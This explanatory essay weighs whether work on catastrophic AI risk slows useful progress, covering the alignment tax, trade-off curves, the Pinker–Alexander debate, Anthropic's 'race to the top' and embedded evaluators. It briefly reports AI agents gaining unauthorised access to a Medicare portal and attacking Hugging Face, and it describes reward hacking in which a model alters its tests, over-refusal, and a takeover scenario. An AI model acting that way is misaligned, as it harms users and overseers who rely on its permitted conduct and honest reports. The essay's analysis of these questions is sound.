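# Does concern about worst-case AI safety slow useful progress? How safety and quality trade off in AI development

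## What safety, quality and progress mean in this dispute

Companies that build artificial intelligence put part of their effort into preventing disasters that have not happened yet, such as AI systems escaping human control or helping someone build a weapon that could kill thousands of people. Critics inside and outside the industry think this effort takes people, money and time away from making AI good and useful, so the technology arrives later and works worse than it could. Others answer that safety work makes AI better. Still others accept that it delays progress but think the delay is justified.

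Part of this disagreement is about facts, and evidence can settle some of it. But a fair amount comes from people using the same words to mean different things. "Safety" covers at least three kinds of work and "progress" at least three kinds of improvement, and people often have different combinations in mind without noticing.

### Kinds of safety

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the evidence by more than 100 independent experts, sorts the risks of AI into three groups by source. The first is misuse, which ranges from scams and fake intimate images to biological weapons. The second is malfunction, which ranges from a chatbot making up a fact to a system operating outside anyone's control. The third is the wide use of AI, which can affect society even when the systems work properly, for instance by changing who has a job.

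The dispute over priorities is mostly about severity, so it doesn't follow that sorting. *Worst-case safety* is work aimed at severe and possibly irreversible outcomes, which include biological weapons and loss of control but exclude most of the other risks. Work on everyday harms deals with fraud, harassment, unfair decisions and other harms that people already experience. Reliability work tries to prevent ordinary failures such as invented facts, broken code and bad advice.

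Some people object to the focus on worst-case AI safety because they care about safety. Korman (2026), in *AI Doom Is Not Cybersecurity*, starts with a case where an AI agent (a system that carries out tasks on a computer by itself) built by OpenAI gained unauthorised access to a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurer. Korman thinks the labs' fixation on a future superintelligence makes this kind of mundane danger worse. Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025) make a related complaint for the advocacy group AlgorithmWatch in *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*. They take long-term risks seriously, but they think extreme positions, whether hopeful or fearful, undermine the governance of AI.

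*Alignment* means making an AI system behave as its developers and users intend, and it matters for both quality and safety. A coding assistant that does what its user asked is more reliable. Researchers who fear losing control of AI hope the same property will hold in a much stronger system, where a failure would be far harder to undo.

### Kinds of progress

*Capability* is what a model can do at its best, and developers usually measure it with benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks. A *frontier model* is one of the most capable models at a given time. *Quality* is how well and how reliably a system does what its users need in real work. *Diffusion* is the spread of a technology into everyday use by people and organizations.

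Capability can run well ahead of quality. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an "evaluation gap", in which results on tests before release do not reliably predict how useful or risky a system will be in practice. Some models were trained on the test questions, and most tests leave out the complications of real tasks. VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *We're living in an AI twilight zone*, called the technology "simultaneously underwhelming in daily use and terrifying in its trajectory". This is two columnists' impression, not a measurement, but both descriptions can be true because "underwhelming" refers to quality and "terrifying" to capability.

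Factors other than model capability slow the diffusion of AI. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, give the example of medicine. AI may well speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials still take years, so a model twice as good at chemistry might leave patients waiting almost as long as before. Kapoor and Narayanan made the broader argument earlier in *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute that groups AI with electricity and the internet.

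Whether the sentence "safety work slowed progress this spring" is true depends on what "safety" and "progress" mean. A hypothetical lab, for example, held back its new coding agent for two months because the agent sometimes deleted files nobody had asked it to touch. The sentence is true if progress means capability, since a more capable model reached the public two months late, but false if progress means quality, since customers got a better tool. If progress means diffusion, the sentence could be true or false, because some customers lost two months of use, while a bank that would have banned the agent after losing a database may now keep it. And if "safety" means worst-case safety, the sentence may not apply to this delay at all, since the lab could have decided on it without considering catastrophe.

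### How developers make a model, and where safety work enters

Developers start by collecting an immense amount of training data, mostly from the internet, which they then clean and sort. Safety work can begin at this stage, because a team can remove material that contains dangerous knowledge before training.

The next stage is bulk training, or pre-training. The model processes billions or trillions of examples, and after each mistake the training program adjusts the strengths of the connections inside the model, called its "weights". According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, this takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The resulting base model has broad knowledge but no settled way of responding to users.

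*Post-training* shapes how a model reasons, answers and refuses. It needs less computing power than pre-training but much more human labour. Developers show the model good examples to imitate and use reinforcement learning, which rewards some outputs and penalises others. The rewards can be based on people's preferences or, in mathematics and programming, on an automatic check of the answer. Developers also use these methods to produce *reasoning models*, which work through a problem at length before they answer.

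*Safety training*, the part of post-training that teaches a model to avoid harmful or unauthorized behaviour, uses much the same methods as the rest of post-training and changes the same weights. A developer might reward a model both for refusing to explain how to culture a pathogen and for answering a microbiology question correctly. Training for either behaviour could make the model worse at the other. Rewards can also go wrong when safety and quality don't conflict. In *reward hacking*, a model scores well in training or on a test without doing the intended task, for instance by altering the program that checks its code. Users would call this poor quality and safety researchers would call it misalignment, but both would want the same fix.

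Developers alternate between post-training and testing until the model meets their specifications. For frontier models, they also test whether the model could do something dangerous, such as help with an attack. In 2025, twelve companies published or updated plans for managing risks as their models grow more capable.

To turn a model into a product, developers connect it to a chat window, web search and other software. At this stage they also add many of the *safeguards*, which are protections around a model in use, such as filters on inputs and outputs, monitoring, and limits on who gets access. Several developers added extra safeguards to new models in 2025 because they could not rule out that the models would help novices develop weapons. After release, the company watches how people use the system and updates it. A company that publishes the model's weights for download gives up much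 of this ability, because it cannot recall the weights and other people can remove the safeguards more easily.

### Three ways safety and usefulness can be related

Safety and usefulness can compete, so that more of one means less of the other. They can also support each other, or they can be independent, in which case a developer can change one without affecting the other.

Economists and game theorists often start from competition. In *To regulate or not* (2019), a mathematical model of a race to build powerful AI, developers must complete a fixed number of steps. Careful developers spend extra resources on safety and move one step per round. Careless ones skip this and move *s* steps per round, where *s* is greater than 1. With 100 steps and *s* at 1.25, the careless developer finishes in 80 rounds and the careful one in 100. The model is useful for working out what racers would do if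 safety slowed them down, but it isn't evidence that safety does so, because it assumes this from the start.

*Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (2023) has a more flexible set-up. A developer divides its resources *X* between safety and performance:

*X* = *X*ₛ + *X*ₚ

Another number, θ, sets how much harder safety becomes as performance rises. If θ is 0.5, a 10 percent gain in performance lowers safety by about 5 percent unless the developer spends more on safety. If θ is zero, that effect disappears, but the first equation still holds, and a chip or an engineer assigned to safety is not working on performance. Safety and performance can therefore compete both in the technology and in the budget, and a finding that θ is zero would rule out only the competition in the technology. Customer demand works against the trade-off, because customers are unlikely to buy a self-driving car that lacks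 either performance or safety.

The case that safety and quality support each other begins with how hard they are to separate. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) points out that a more capable system causes fewer random accidents but could do more harm in malicious hands. The paper gave each of 26 chat models a single capability score based on 12 benchmarks, using the combination of results that varied most between models (it captured about 71 percent of the variation). It then checked whether models that rank high on capability also rank high on tests described as safety tests. A high correlation means the test largely measures capability, a low one, which the paper puts at under 40 percent, means it measures something separate, and a negative one means that models get less safe as they get more capable.

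For MT-Bench, a set of 80 multi-part questions that people had used to measure alignment with human preferences, the correlation was 78.7 percent, higher than the 67.5 percent average among the capability benchmarks themselves. Ren and colleagues take this as a warning that a lab can raise such a score by training a bigger model and then advertise the result as safety research, rather than as evidence that building better models takes care of safety. Their method compares different models, so it cannot show what happens to one model when its developer adds safety training.

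Some safety researchers aim to improve safety independently of capability. *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (2022) recommends work that improves the ratio of safety to capability. Its example is anomaly detection, the ability to notice that an input is unlike anything in training. More accurate models tend to be better at this, but researchers can also improve it without raising accuracy. The paper also warns against treating safety research as opposed to capability research, because greater capability has mixed effects on safety.

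### The trade-off curve

Suppose a lab scores its assistant on usefulness, measured by how many of 100 ordinary work tasks it completes, and on safety, measured by how many of 100 dangerous requests it refuses. With the best methods available, the lab could build an assistant that scores 90 on usefulness and 60 on safety, or 85 and 80, or 70 and 95 (all invented numbers). The trade-off curve runs through these points and shows the most usefulness that current methods allow at each level of safety.

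A lab that scores 85 on usefulness and 80 on safety is on the curve. If it wants 95 on safety, it has to accept 70 on usefulness. Usefulness also falls faster as safety rises. Going from 60 to 80 on safety lowers usefulness by 5 points, and going from 80 to 95 lowers it by 15.

Another lab scores 75 for usefulness and 70 for safety. Its filter blocks every message that contains the word "virus", including questions about computer viruses, and misses dangerous requests that avoid the word. This lab is inside the curve, because a filter that assesses the whole message could raise both scores, to 85 and 80. Research can also move the curve itself. If someone invents a training method that makes 85 and 92 possible, a lab at 85 and 80 could gain 12 points of safety without losing any usefulness.

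This is how two sound experiments can seem to contradict each other. If a lab improves safety at no cost to usefulness, it may simply have started inside the curve, and the next improvement may be expensive. If another lab loses usefulness, that is the price of one method, and a better method may be cheaper. Nobody observes the curve, only the points that labs have reached. (Nor is the better filter quite free, since somebody has to build it.)

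How a lab balances safety against progress depends partly on its rivals. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) treats it as familiar that competition leads labs to underinvest in safety, and divides the pressure to race into three parts: impatience for future gains, the share of a common disaster that would fall on others, and the contest to come first.

### Five channels through which safety could slow progress

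1. A model can lose capability through safety training. The usual name for the loss is the *alignment tax*, or the *safety tax* in work on reasoning models.
2. Safeguards and trained refusals can block legitimate use. *Over-refusal* means refusing or blocking a legitimate request because it resembles a harmful one, as when a nurse asks about a lethal dose in order to avoid it.
3. Safety work takes time and computing power. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) uses "alignment tax" for this burden too, which invites confusion, because a lab can lose a month to testing without its model losing a single benchmark point.
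4. People, money and attention can go to catastrophic risk when they might have gone to quality, or to everyday harms. This is the channel that most concerns Korman and AlgorithmWatch.
5. Fear of catastrophe can lead to rules, whether a company's own or a government's, that delay a release or forbid a use. Companies' risk management remained largely voluntary in early 2026, though a few legal regimes had begun to require parts of it.

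The five channels do not all slow the same thing. A filter that interrupts a model can make it worse to work with without reducing its capability, and a rule can stop hospitals from using a system that has lost neither capability nor quality. In all five, the slowdown is a side effect. *Pacing*, by contrast, means deliberately limiting how fast AI capabilities advance so that safety work can keep up. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) recounts that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for pacing in September 2026 and that the heads of several rival companies voiced support.

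### Who takes part

The AI safety debate has more than two sides, though news coverage tends to present only two. *The AI safety debate is confusing* (McQue, 2026) describes a range of competing voices and ideologies. *Views on AI aren't binary* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2023) objects to the habit of setting an "ethics" camp, concerned with present harms, against an "alignment" camp, concerned with future ones. Accelerationists, who want capability to grow as fast as possible, disagree with both camps.

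Kapoor and colleagues sort people by two questions: whether they take seriously AI's power to transform society, and whether they take seriously the human and organizational obstacles to that transformation. Many AI chief executives and some of the industry's fiercest critics take the power seriously but pay little attention to the obstacles, which is why both groups talk so much about how fast capabilities are advancing. People who mainly want to protect existing professions and institutions take the obstacles seriously but pay little attention to the power. Kapoor and colleagues place themselves in the group that takes both seriously, where most people would like to be.

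The best-known exchange of autumn 2026 was between the psychologist Steven Pinker and the blogger and psychiatrist Scott Alexander. In *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander*, Pinker (2026) calls most scenarios of AI doom preposterous. His subtitle grants that the dangers are real and warns that "doomerism may be counterproductive". In *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, Alexander (2026) calls Pinker's public writing on the subject dishonorable. In *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*, Pinker (2026) reports that Alexander has put the chance of human extinction from AI at between one in five and one in three. Pinker says they agree on almost everything else.

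## The case that worst-case concern holds back useful AI

Pinker objects to predictions of AI doom, not to making AI safe, and the subtitle of his November essay refers to "the difference between AI safety and AI doom". The essay opens with an example of such a prediction from *AI 2027*, a pair of scenarios that Alexander and several co-authors published in April 2025. In the darker one, a superintelligent AI (one far more capable than people) cures most diseases and ends poverty while it bides its time. When humans get in the way of its expansion, it kills almost everyone with biological weapons. Pinker notes that Alexander and his co-authors considered 2027 the most likely year, which was about six weeks away when he wrote. His point is a little unfair, since the passage he quotes sets the killing in mid-2030.

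Pinker explains what he means by safety most clearly in an older essay, *Tech Prophecy and the Underappreciated Causal Power of Ideas* (2019). He treats AI like any other technology, which engineers build in small steps, test before they use it and keep adjusting "for efficacy and safety". Death rates from accidents at work, at home and in transport have fallen by more than 95 percent since their highs in the first half of the 20th century. Governments and engineers achieved this by studying accident statistics, then changing designs and writing rules. Pinker complains that people who predict AI disaster write as if this history hadn't happened and engineers will suddenly give an untested machine control of the physical world.

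He also calls the best-known scenarios self-refuting. In one, people tell an AI to make paper clips and it turns everything into paper clips, including human bodies. For that to happen, he argues, people would have to be smart enough to build an all-powerful machine but foolish enough to put it in charge without testing it. The machine would have to be smart enough to turn one element into another but unable to understand what its owners meant.

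If Pinker is right, a separate effort against imagined catastrophes buys little safety that good engineering wouldn't have supplied anyway. It may also do harm. In the 2019 essay he blames panic about suitcase nuclear bombs and home-made bioweapons for pushing governments into mass collection of phone records, which he considers useless. In the book *Enlightenment Now* (2018) he worries about fatalism, and cites a 2013 survey in four English-speaking countries. Among people who thought our way of life would probably end within a century, a majority agreed that a grim future means looking after ourselves and those we love. (The survey can't show whether the gloom caused the attitude.)

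Pinker still supports regulation. In *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl*, a satire in the novelist's voice, Robbins (2026) observes that both men think AI is dangerous and want rules for it, but neither wants to ban it. Pinker's safeguards include legal liability for harm. Alexander would go further by limiting computing power, and he sees a permanent ban on smarter-than-human minds as the alternative if alignment research fails.

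### Lost investment and lost lives

Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chip company Nvidia, makes a more practical complaint. He said in January 2026 that when 90 percent of the messaging is about the end of the world, "we're scaring people from making the investments in AI that makes it safer". In TechSpot's fuller quotation, he adds that these investments also make AI more functional, productive and useful. Huang is claiming both that frightening talk reduces investment and that the lost investment would have made AI safer. Gizmodo pointed out that he offered no support for the second claim.

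Huang has since argued that apocalyptic warnings can leave critical jobs short of workers, as Ma (2026) reported in *Jensen Huang says some CEOs have a 'God complex'*. In a July interview with Axios (2026), he called both the end of humanity and the prediction that AI will destroy half of American jobs "complete nonsense." He said that scaring workers and companies away from AI was the greater danger, and that policymakers should not restrict it because of scenarios that have not materialized. Huang therefore uses "doom" much more broadly than Pinker does. Someone could agree with him about extinction and still expect many people to lose their jobs.

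Techno-optimists see technology as the main source of human welfare. One of them, the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, argues in his *Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023) that any slowing of AI will lead to deaths, and he likens deaths that AI could have prevented to murder. *Will AI kill us all?*, an essay on the Progress Forum, makes the milder argument that fear of AI doom could lead to rules that stop the technology or drastically slow it, depriving everyone of enormous benefits. The essay also criticizes both camps, describing pessimists as often fatalistic and optimists as often complacent.

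### Closed AI, and the race with China

In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had also worked at OpenAI, resigned from Anthropic and warned publicly that AI could destroy humanity. Anthropic's head of alignment science, Evan Hubinger, then put the chance of AI causing human extinction within a decade at 10 percent. Two weeks later Matthew Petti argued in the libertarian magazine Reason that such fears were making AI less safe.

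Petti worries more about who controls AI than about how soon it arrives. If regulators and industry leaders believe AI could end the world, they will try to keep it in a few hands, which Petti thinks would produce an unaccountable monopoly. A ban on uncontrolled research would leave the public knowing less about what AI can do and without the tools to defend itself against people who misuse it. He finds even the hopeful ending of *AI 2027* alarming, because in it the US government forces all the AI labs to consolidate under presidential control and a benevolent AI ends up running a world government.

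The Trump administration also objects to slowing down because of competition with China. Open Magazine's *AI’s Brake War* (2026) reports that President Trump answered calls for a slower pace with "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" and warned that tighter safety rules could give China an edge. The economist Tyler Cowen made a similar point in Marginal Revolution's *Thursday assorted links* (2023), where he complained that Alexander had ignored "the all-critical China argument" and the fact that AI development was "happening anyway". If one country's restraint only changes who reaches the frontier first, that country gives up its lead without making anyone safer.

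This argument does not depend on catastrophe being unlikely. A person who thinks advanced AI is extremely dangerous might be especially worried about which government has it. But Trump also dismissed fears of AI "taking over the World" as "a HOAX".

The China argument assumes that Chinese labs would keep advancing at nearly the same speed if American labs slowed down. American officials have given a reason to doubt this. Axios reported in July that the White House's top science official had accused the Chinese company Moonshot AI of building its Kimi model by distilling Anthropic's technology, which means training Kimi on the outputs of Anthropic's AI. If Chinese labs rely on such copying, slower progress at American labs would slow them too, at least somewhat. An agreement that included China would remove the problem, and China says it favours cooperation, but an agreement is worth little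 unless each side can check that the other is keeping it.

### Who gains from the argument

Nvidia sells chips to the companies that build AI, so it loses money if fear slows them down. It is a major supplier to both OpenAI and Anthropic, and it has also been investing in its customers. In September, Axios' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang* (2026) reported that Huang answered the charge that this is circular by saying, "We put in one, and a hundred comes back in." By then, Silicon Valley firms had also given more than $100 million to new political committees that would promote AI before the 2026 midterm elections, according to Gizmodo, which cited the *Wall Street Journal*.

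Johnston (2026), in *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, collected more than 10,000 Twitter posts attacking people who warn about AI and sorted them into nine types. All nine spiked just after Coxon's resignation. Much of the traffic came from accounts with ties to the White House, to industry-backed political groups or to Andreessen's venture capital firm, which funds some of those groups. But the sample also included heavy posters with no known industry ties, and Johnston, who sympathizes with the safety side, grants that its groups are well funded too. The study can't show how many people would have held these opinions anyway.

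In January, Huang called the executives who warn about AI "deeply conflicted", according to Windows Central, and he has since suggested that some of them want regulations that favour their own companies. Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, replies that the heads of the AI companies were giving the same warnings before they had companies. He also cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, most of them academics. Over half put the chance of extinction or similarly permanent disempowerment at 10 percent or more, and 72 percent wanted safety research to have higher priority.

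That is a good answer to Huang but not to Petti, who thinks the fear is entirely sincere, even "almost religious". Sincere people can still bring about a monopoly. We also can't judge from Nvidia's sales whether Huang is wrong. Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of the AI industry, shares part of Huang's view. Marcus (2026) argues in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* that AI is already doing harm and that "constant focus on absurd end-of-the-world fantasies has made the situation worse".

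### The argument in four premises

With the China argument set aside, the case comes down to this:

1. An AI catastrophe is improbable, or nobody can foresee it well enough to prepare for it.
2. Effort is limited, so work on catastrophe takes people, money and attention from making AI useful and from fixing the harms it already does.
3. People learn more about making AI safe by deploying it early than by speculating about it.
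4. The benefits lost to caution are real, even though nobody sees them.

Researchers can test the second and third premises by looking at where people and money go and at how developers found and fixed past failures. The fourth is partly testable, because it depends on what else delays the benefits. Nobody can run the experiment that would settle the first, but it rests on smaller claims that can turn out wrong, and some already have.

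The claim that worst-case outcomes are improbable is hard to reconcile with the claim that nobody can calculate their odds, because calling the odds low requires some estimate of them. Cowen invoked Knightian uncertainty, the economist's term for a situation in which the odds can't be calculated. Pinker, as Robbins quotes him, calls Alexander's percentages "moods with decimal points".

Pinker's main argument for low odds is that doom requires too many things to go wrong. In a passage that Cowen posted as Marginal Revolution's *Steven Pinker on existential risk* (2023), Pinker describes believers adding "one dubious assumption after another" to a chain of abstract reasoning. How much this lowers the odds depends on how dubious the assumptions are. Suppose a catastrophe needs five independent steps. If each has a 30 percent chance, the chance of all five is about 0.2 percent. If each has a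 70 percent chance, it is about 17 percent, not far below the bottom of Alexander's range. So Pinker would need to examine each step to show that the odds are low.

Alexander's October letter addresses the first step, whether AI will become more intelligent than people. Pinker had argued that intelligence is not a single quantity that can keep rising. In his view, any intelligent system is a mechanism that handles some problems well and others badly, and it can only learn about the world through observation and experiment. Alexander answers that GPT-6 is plainly more intelligent than OpenAI's GPT-3, and that GPT-9 will be more intelligent again. The models that translate best also tend to write the best sonnets and make the best political forecasts, often without special training in those skills. Studies have found a similar general factor of intelligence in rats, primates and birds.

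Alexander then reviews Pinker's past predictions about AI. In 2022 the two took part in a debate over models that could not work out how many trophies are on a table after someone adds one to the two already there. Alexander expected larger models to get this right, and Pinker guessed that they wouldn't. GPT-4 could do it easily, and an OpenAI model has since solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. In 2023 Pinker doubted that AI would "improve exponentially". Alexander concedes that progress will level off one day, but he sees no reason to expect it to stop just short of human ability.

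Alexander's forecasts were clearly better than Pinker's. In a 2019 essay, Pinker limited AI's successes to problems that need no "stepwise, hierarchical, or abstract reasoning", which is now badly out of date. The point about observation and experiment holds up better. Mathematical proofs don't need a laboratory, so an AI could outdo every living mathematician and still have to wait for cells to grow in a biology experiment.

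Pinker also argues that being smart is not the same as wanting something, so a superintelligent machine need not want to dominate anyone. This is true, but it weakens his own case against the paper-clip story. If goals are separate from intelligence, a machine could understand perfectly what its owners meant and still pursue something else. Alexander thinks that AI systems can acquire goals their builders never intended, and the OpenAI agent that got into the Medicare portal suggests, at least, that testing before release doesn't catch everything. Pinker adds that machines depend on people for chips and electricity, but Alexander expects people to give up that control willingly.

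The effort available for AI work is limited at any given moment. This is less certain over several years, because fear of catastrophe also brings in researchers and donors who might otherwise not have worked on AI or funded it. Attention may be scarcer than money, and experiments on whether talk of extinction makes people care less about present harms are direct evidence on this. Marcus wants effort freed from worst-case concerns to go toward the harms AI is doing now, while Huang wants more investment and wider use.

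Cowen asked Alexander whether "we can't fix for more safety until we see more of the progress". The history of accidents supports him, since engineers had to learn from crashes to make cars safe. They could do so because each crash did limited damage and there were enough crashes to count. Learning from failures works well for a coding agent that deletes files, but badly for a failure that nobody can undo. A long record without an irreversible failure is also weak evidence that one won't happen. *Why Can't Steven Pinker and AI Safety Altruists Get Along?* (2018) made a related point about Pinker's history of violence, arguing that violence can decline for centuries while the chance of a rare, civilization-wide disaster goes up.

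Learning from use also takes time. If a lab releases models faster than it can understand their failures, it learns less from each one. This is one reason Amodei, who wants to control the pace of frontier AI development, would still let technical progress continue.

When caution delays a cure, nobody counts the patients who die waiting for it, so regulators and the public probably give such losses too little weight. They probably also give too little weight to the disasters that caution prevents, because nobody can point to an epidemic that a filter stopped.

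This premise is also in some tension with Pinker's reasons for doubting doom. He argues that an AI could not suddenly become all-powerful because it would have to learn about the world one domain at a time, at the pace of physical events. The same constraint would prevent it from suddenly curing cancer. If clinical trials take up most of the wait for new treatments, as Kapoor and colleagues suggest, a few months' delay at an AI lab may harm patients much less than techno-optimists suppose.

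## The case that the choice between safety and quality is falsely posed

Andreessen and the people who want to slow AI down agree that more caution means less AI, or later AI. Two groups think this misdescribes the choice. Some AI labs, especially Anthropic, hold that much of safety is good engineering that customers want anyway, and that competition can spread the rest. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan, Sayash Kapoor and Rishi Bommasani think people pay too much attention to the labs. They think hospitals, companies and governments largely determine how fast AI does good and how much harm it does.

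### Safety that customers want

A coding assistant that follows instructions, admits when it is unsure and doesn't cheat is both a better and safer product. In the standard early example, OpenAI's InstructGPT of 2022, people preferred the answers of a small model trained on human feedback to those of a far larger model without that training.

Customers do push labs to make their models more trustworthy. The otherwise sceptical essay *Don't rely on a race to the top* describes a time when OpenAI and Anthropic both had models that users found untrustworthy. Neither company wanted this, and one chief executive promised on a Sunday to ship some of the fixes that day. Once either company finds a fix, the other has to find one quickly too.

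This only works for failures that customers notice. If a model alters the tests so that its broken code passes, and nobody finds out for months, it will look better than a rival that reports that it couldn't finish the task. Competition could then favour the lab whose model's cheating is hardest to detect.

### The race to the top

Many safety practices don't improve the product at all. For these, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, relies on a mechanism he calls the "race to the top", in which one lab adopts a responsible practice that its rivals lack and some sought-after engineers choose that lab because of it. He writes that Anthropic has recruited thousands of people, many of whom came because of such a practice. He asks them to tell the companies they turned down what the practice was. "Almost without fail", he says, those companies become much more interested in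 it after a few recruits have told them.

Customers and journalists sometimes have the same effect. Rivals can also adopt safety techniques the first lab publishes, and its published risk analyses help the public oversee the whole industry.

Amodei denies that this means rushing to build safe AI before somebody else builds unsafe AI, but he admits there is "a real tension". A leading company can do more to pull the others upward, "but being ahead also accelerates the field". He says Anthropic has handled the tension imperfectly and made many mistakes.

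Amodei also says that Anthropic has often given up revenue or a substantial part of its commercial lead. In October 2026 he listed nine such decisions in a reply to Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI. One concerned Mythos, a class of models that Anthropic had in February but did not release generally until June, when it had stronger safeguards against their use in cyberattacks. *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026) quotes him as writing, "We likely sacrificed a significant chunk of a several-month model lead".

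Calvin's own list, which Mowshowitz (2026) reproduces in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, includes $500 billion in computing deals, heavy spending on using AI to speed up AI research, and a draft bill that would have overridden significant parts of state law. Amodei called the deals and the research spending ordinary business, and conceded that Anthropic could have handled the bill better. Mowshowitz accepts that Amodei's nine decisions were expensive, but thinks other considerations forced Anthropic to make several of them.

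The Mythos delay counts against the simplest form of the labs' argument, that safety always makes a better product. If it did, Anthropic would not have lost part of its lead by waiting for better safeguards. The race to the top is a theory of how to spread safety practices that have drawbacks for the labs that adopt them.

### What rivals copied and what they didn't

A rival that adopts a practice after Anthropic might have done so anyway. It would be better evidence of Anthropic's influence if a rival adopted an expensive practice, implemented it seriously and kept it when competition got tougher.

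Anthropic's usual example is its Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023, which required stricter safeguards once a model reached certain levels of dangerous capability. Anthropic (2026) says that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within a few months. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund, says eleven other companies have now adopted them, and the frameworks have served as a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union. Meta, however, took 17 months to publish its framework.

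*Two Anthropics* raises the harder problem that large labs under similar pressure from regulators may have arrived at similar frameworks independently. Karnofsky (2026), in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, also recalls that he developed and pitched the idea for these frameworks in 2023 with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, well before he joined Anthropic full-time. Some labs may therefore have been responding to METR's proposal as much as to Anthropic's example.

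Filters that block help with biological weapons are a better test, because they are expensive to run and annoy customers. Anthropic switched on its strongest version in May 2025 and says that some other companies have since added similar ones. But Amodei says that rivals sometimes use the strictness of Anthropic's biological safeguards as a selling point against it. Competition for customers who respond to that pitch discourages strict safeguards.

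The most recent test of this case involves outside evaluators. In September 2026 Anthropic promised to let independent evaluators work inside the company with access like an employee's, and Sam Altman promised the same for OpenAI on September 12. Six days later, AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, also cited calls for embedded evaluators from Elon Musk, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Satya Nadella of Microsoft.

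Altman made his promise quickly, but he had reasons of his own. OpenAI's agents had recently attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes his promise as coming amid the alarm that followed. Companies had also pledged, in an accord with the White House, to work with outside evaluators.

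The two labs then offered outside evaluators different levels of access. In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had begun receiving employee-like access. A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organizations, including METR, that would study particular questions. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four seemed free to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages.

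*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes the terms for one of the four, Apollo Research, which will have six people at OpenAI for four months. Apollo cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. OpenAI may ask for redactions to protect confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. OpenAI has so far copied the practice in a weaker form, though it says that no standards exist yet for such arrangements and that it expects to deepen them.

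The most demanding promise did not spread to other companies. The original Responsible Scaling Policy implied that Anthropic would stop developing a model that it could not make safe enough. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped this promise, arguing that some commitments only make sense if other companies match them. It now promises to delay a model in some circumstances, but only "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead", as quoted in Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* (2026).

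Williams and Freund point out that Anthropic's old promise always had an escape clause, and think it is better to be honest than to keep a commitment nobody will follow. Anthropic also left its existing safeguards in place and promised to try to match any rival's more effective ones at comparable cost. But Williams and Freund worry about a race to the bottom, in which other companies use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

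This is roughly the pattern to expect if most of the pressure comes from recruits and journalists. They can see whether a lab has published a framework or invited evaluators in, but they can't easily tell how much the evaluators are allowed to read or whether the lab would keep a promise to stop.

CA23 (2026), in *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, calls the strategy deeply flawed but thinks Anthropic has probably improved some of its competitors' safety practices. It is harder to say whether this outweighs the acceleration of AI development. Zarkesh (2026), who led a research infrastructure team at Anthropic before quitting that year, doubts it in *A Letter to My Former Colleagues*. Zarkesh credits the company with important precedents and real sacrifices, but writes that it was once unsure whether to do capabilities research at all, then aimed to stay near the frontier without accelerating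 it, and finally came to see pushing ahead as desirable.

Zarkesh thinks the strategy also distorts judgment. Anthropic justifies its place at the frontier partly by distrusting whoever would lead instead, so if the race to the top succeeds and its rivals behave better, it has less reason to race them and should find it easier to slow down. But Zarkesh saw that any decision that risked falling behind needed a very strong justification.

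### Safety measures that only cost

The main objection to the labs' view is that some safety measures give customers nothing. Protecting a model's weights from the most capable state hackers, for example, does very little for a customer who wants working code. Anthropic quotes a report by the research organization RAND that calls this level of security "currently not possible" and says it would probably need help from the national security community.

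The biological filters are similar. Karnofsky says Anthropic had to make them cheap enough to run, deal with customers whose harmless requests they blocked, and decide who deserved an exemption. He thinks the company would not have achieved this level of protection without something like the scaling policy, but he is unsure that the goal was worth all the energy it got. He sensibly aims, in general, for the most risk reduction "per unit of business pain", which presupposes that safety and business conflict.

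Customers won't pay for these measures because most of the people protected by them are not the lab's customers. The labs' argument is therefore strongest for everyday reliability and weakest for defences against mass-casualty weapons, and the critics' complaint is about worst-case safety. *Don't rely on a race to the top* adds that pressure to be safer doesn't guarantee that nobody acts unsafely. If one careless developer can cause a catastrophe, improvements by the others don't help much, so the essay calls for regulation to set a minimum.

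### AI as normal technology

Narayanan and Kapoor start from how earlier technologies spread. In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, they distinguish invention, which produces new methods such as large language models, innovation, which turns those methods into products, and adoption, in which people and organizations start using them. Each stage has its own speed limit, and they expect AI to take decades to transform the economy.

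Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, conclude that AI's benefits and risks arise when people deploy it, not when a lab develops it. Society therefore has many chances to shape those effects, and less reason to worry about how fast capability grows. If this is right, slowing frontier development would improve safety less than supporters of a slowdown hope.

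Clinical trials hold up new drugs, and Kapoor and colleagues think the useful question, which people often don't reach, is whether drug testing itself can become faster. They would study what prevents researchers from testing more drugs by computer simulation, and how regulators might change their procedures. These problems don't depend on how much an AI lab spends on safety.

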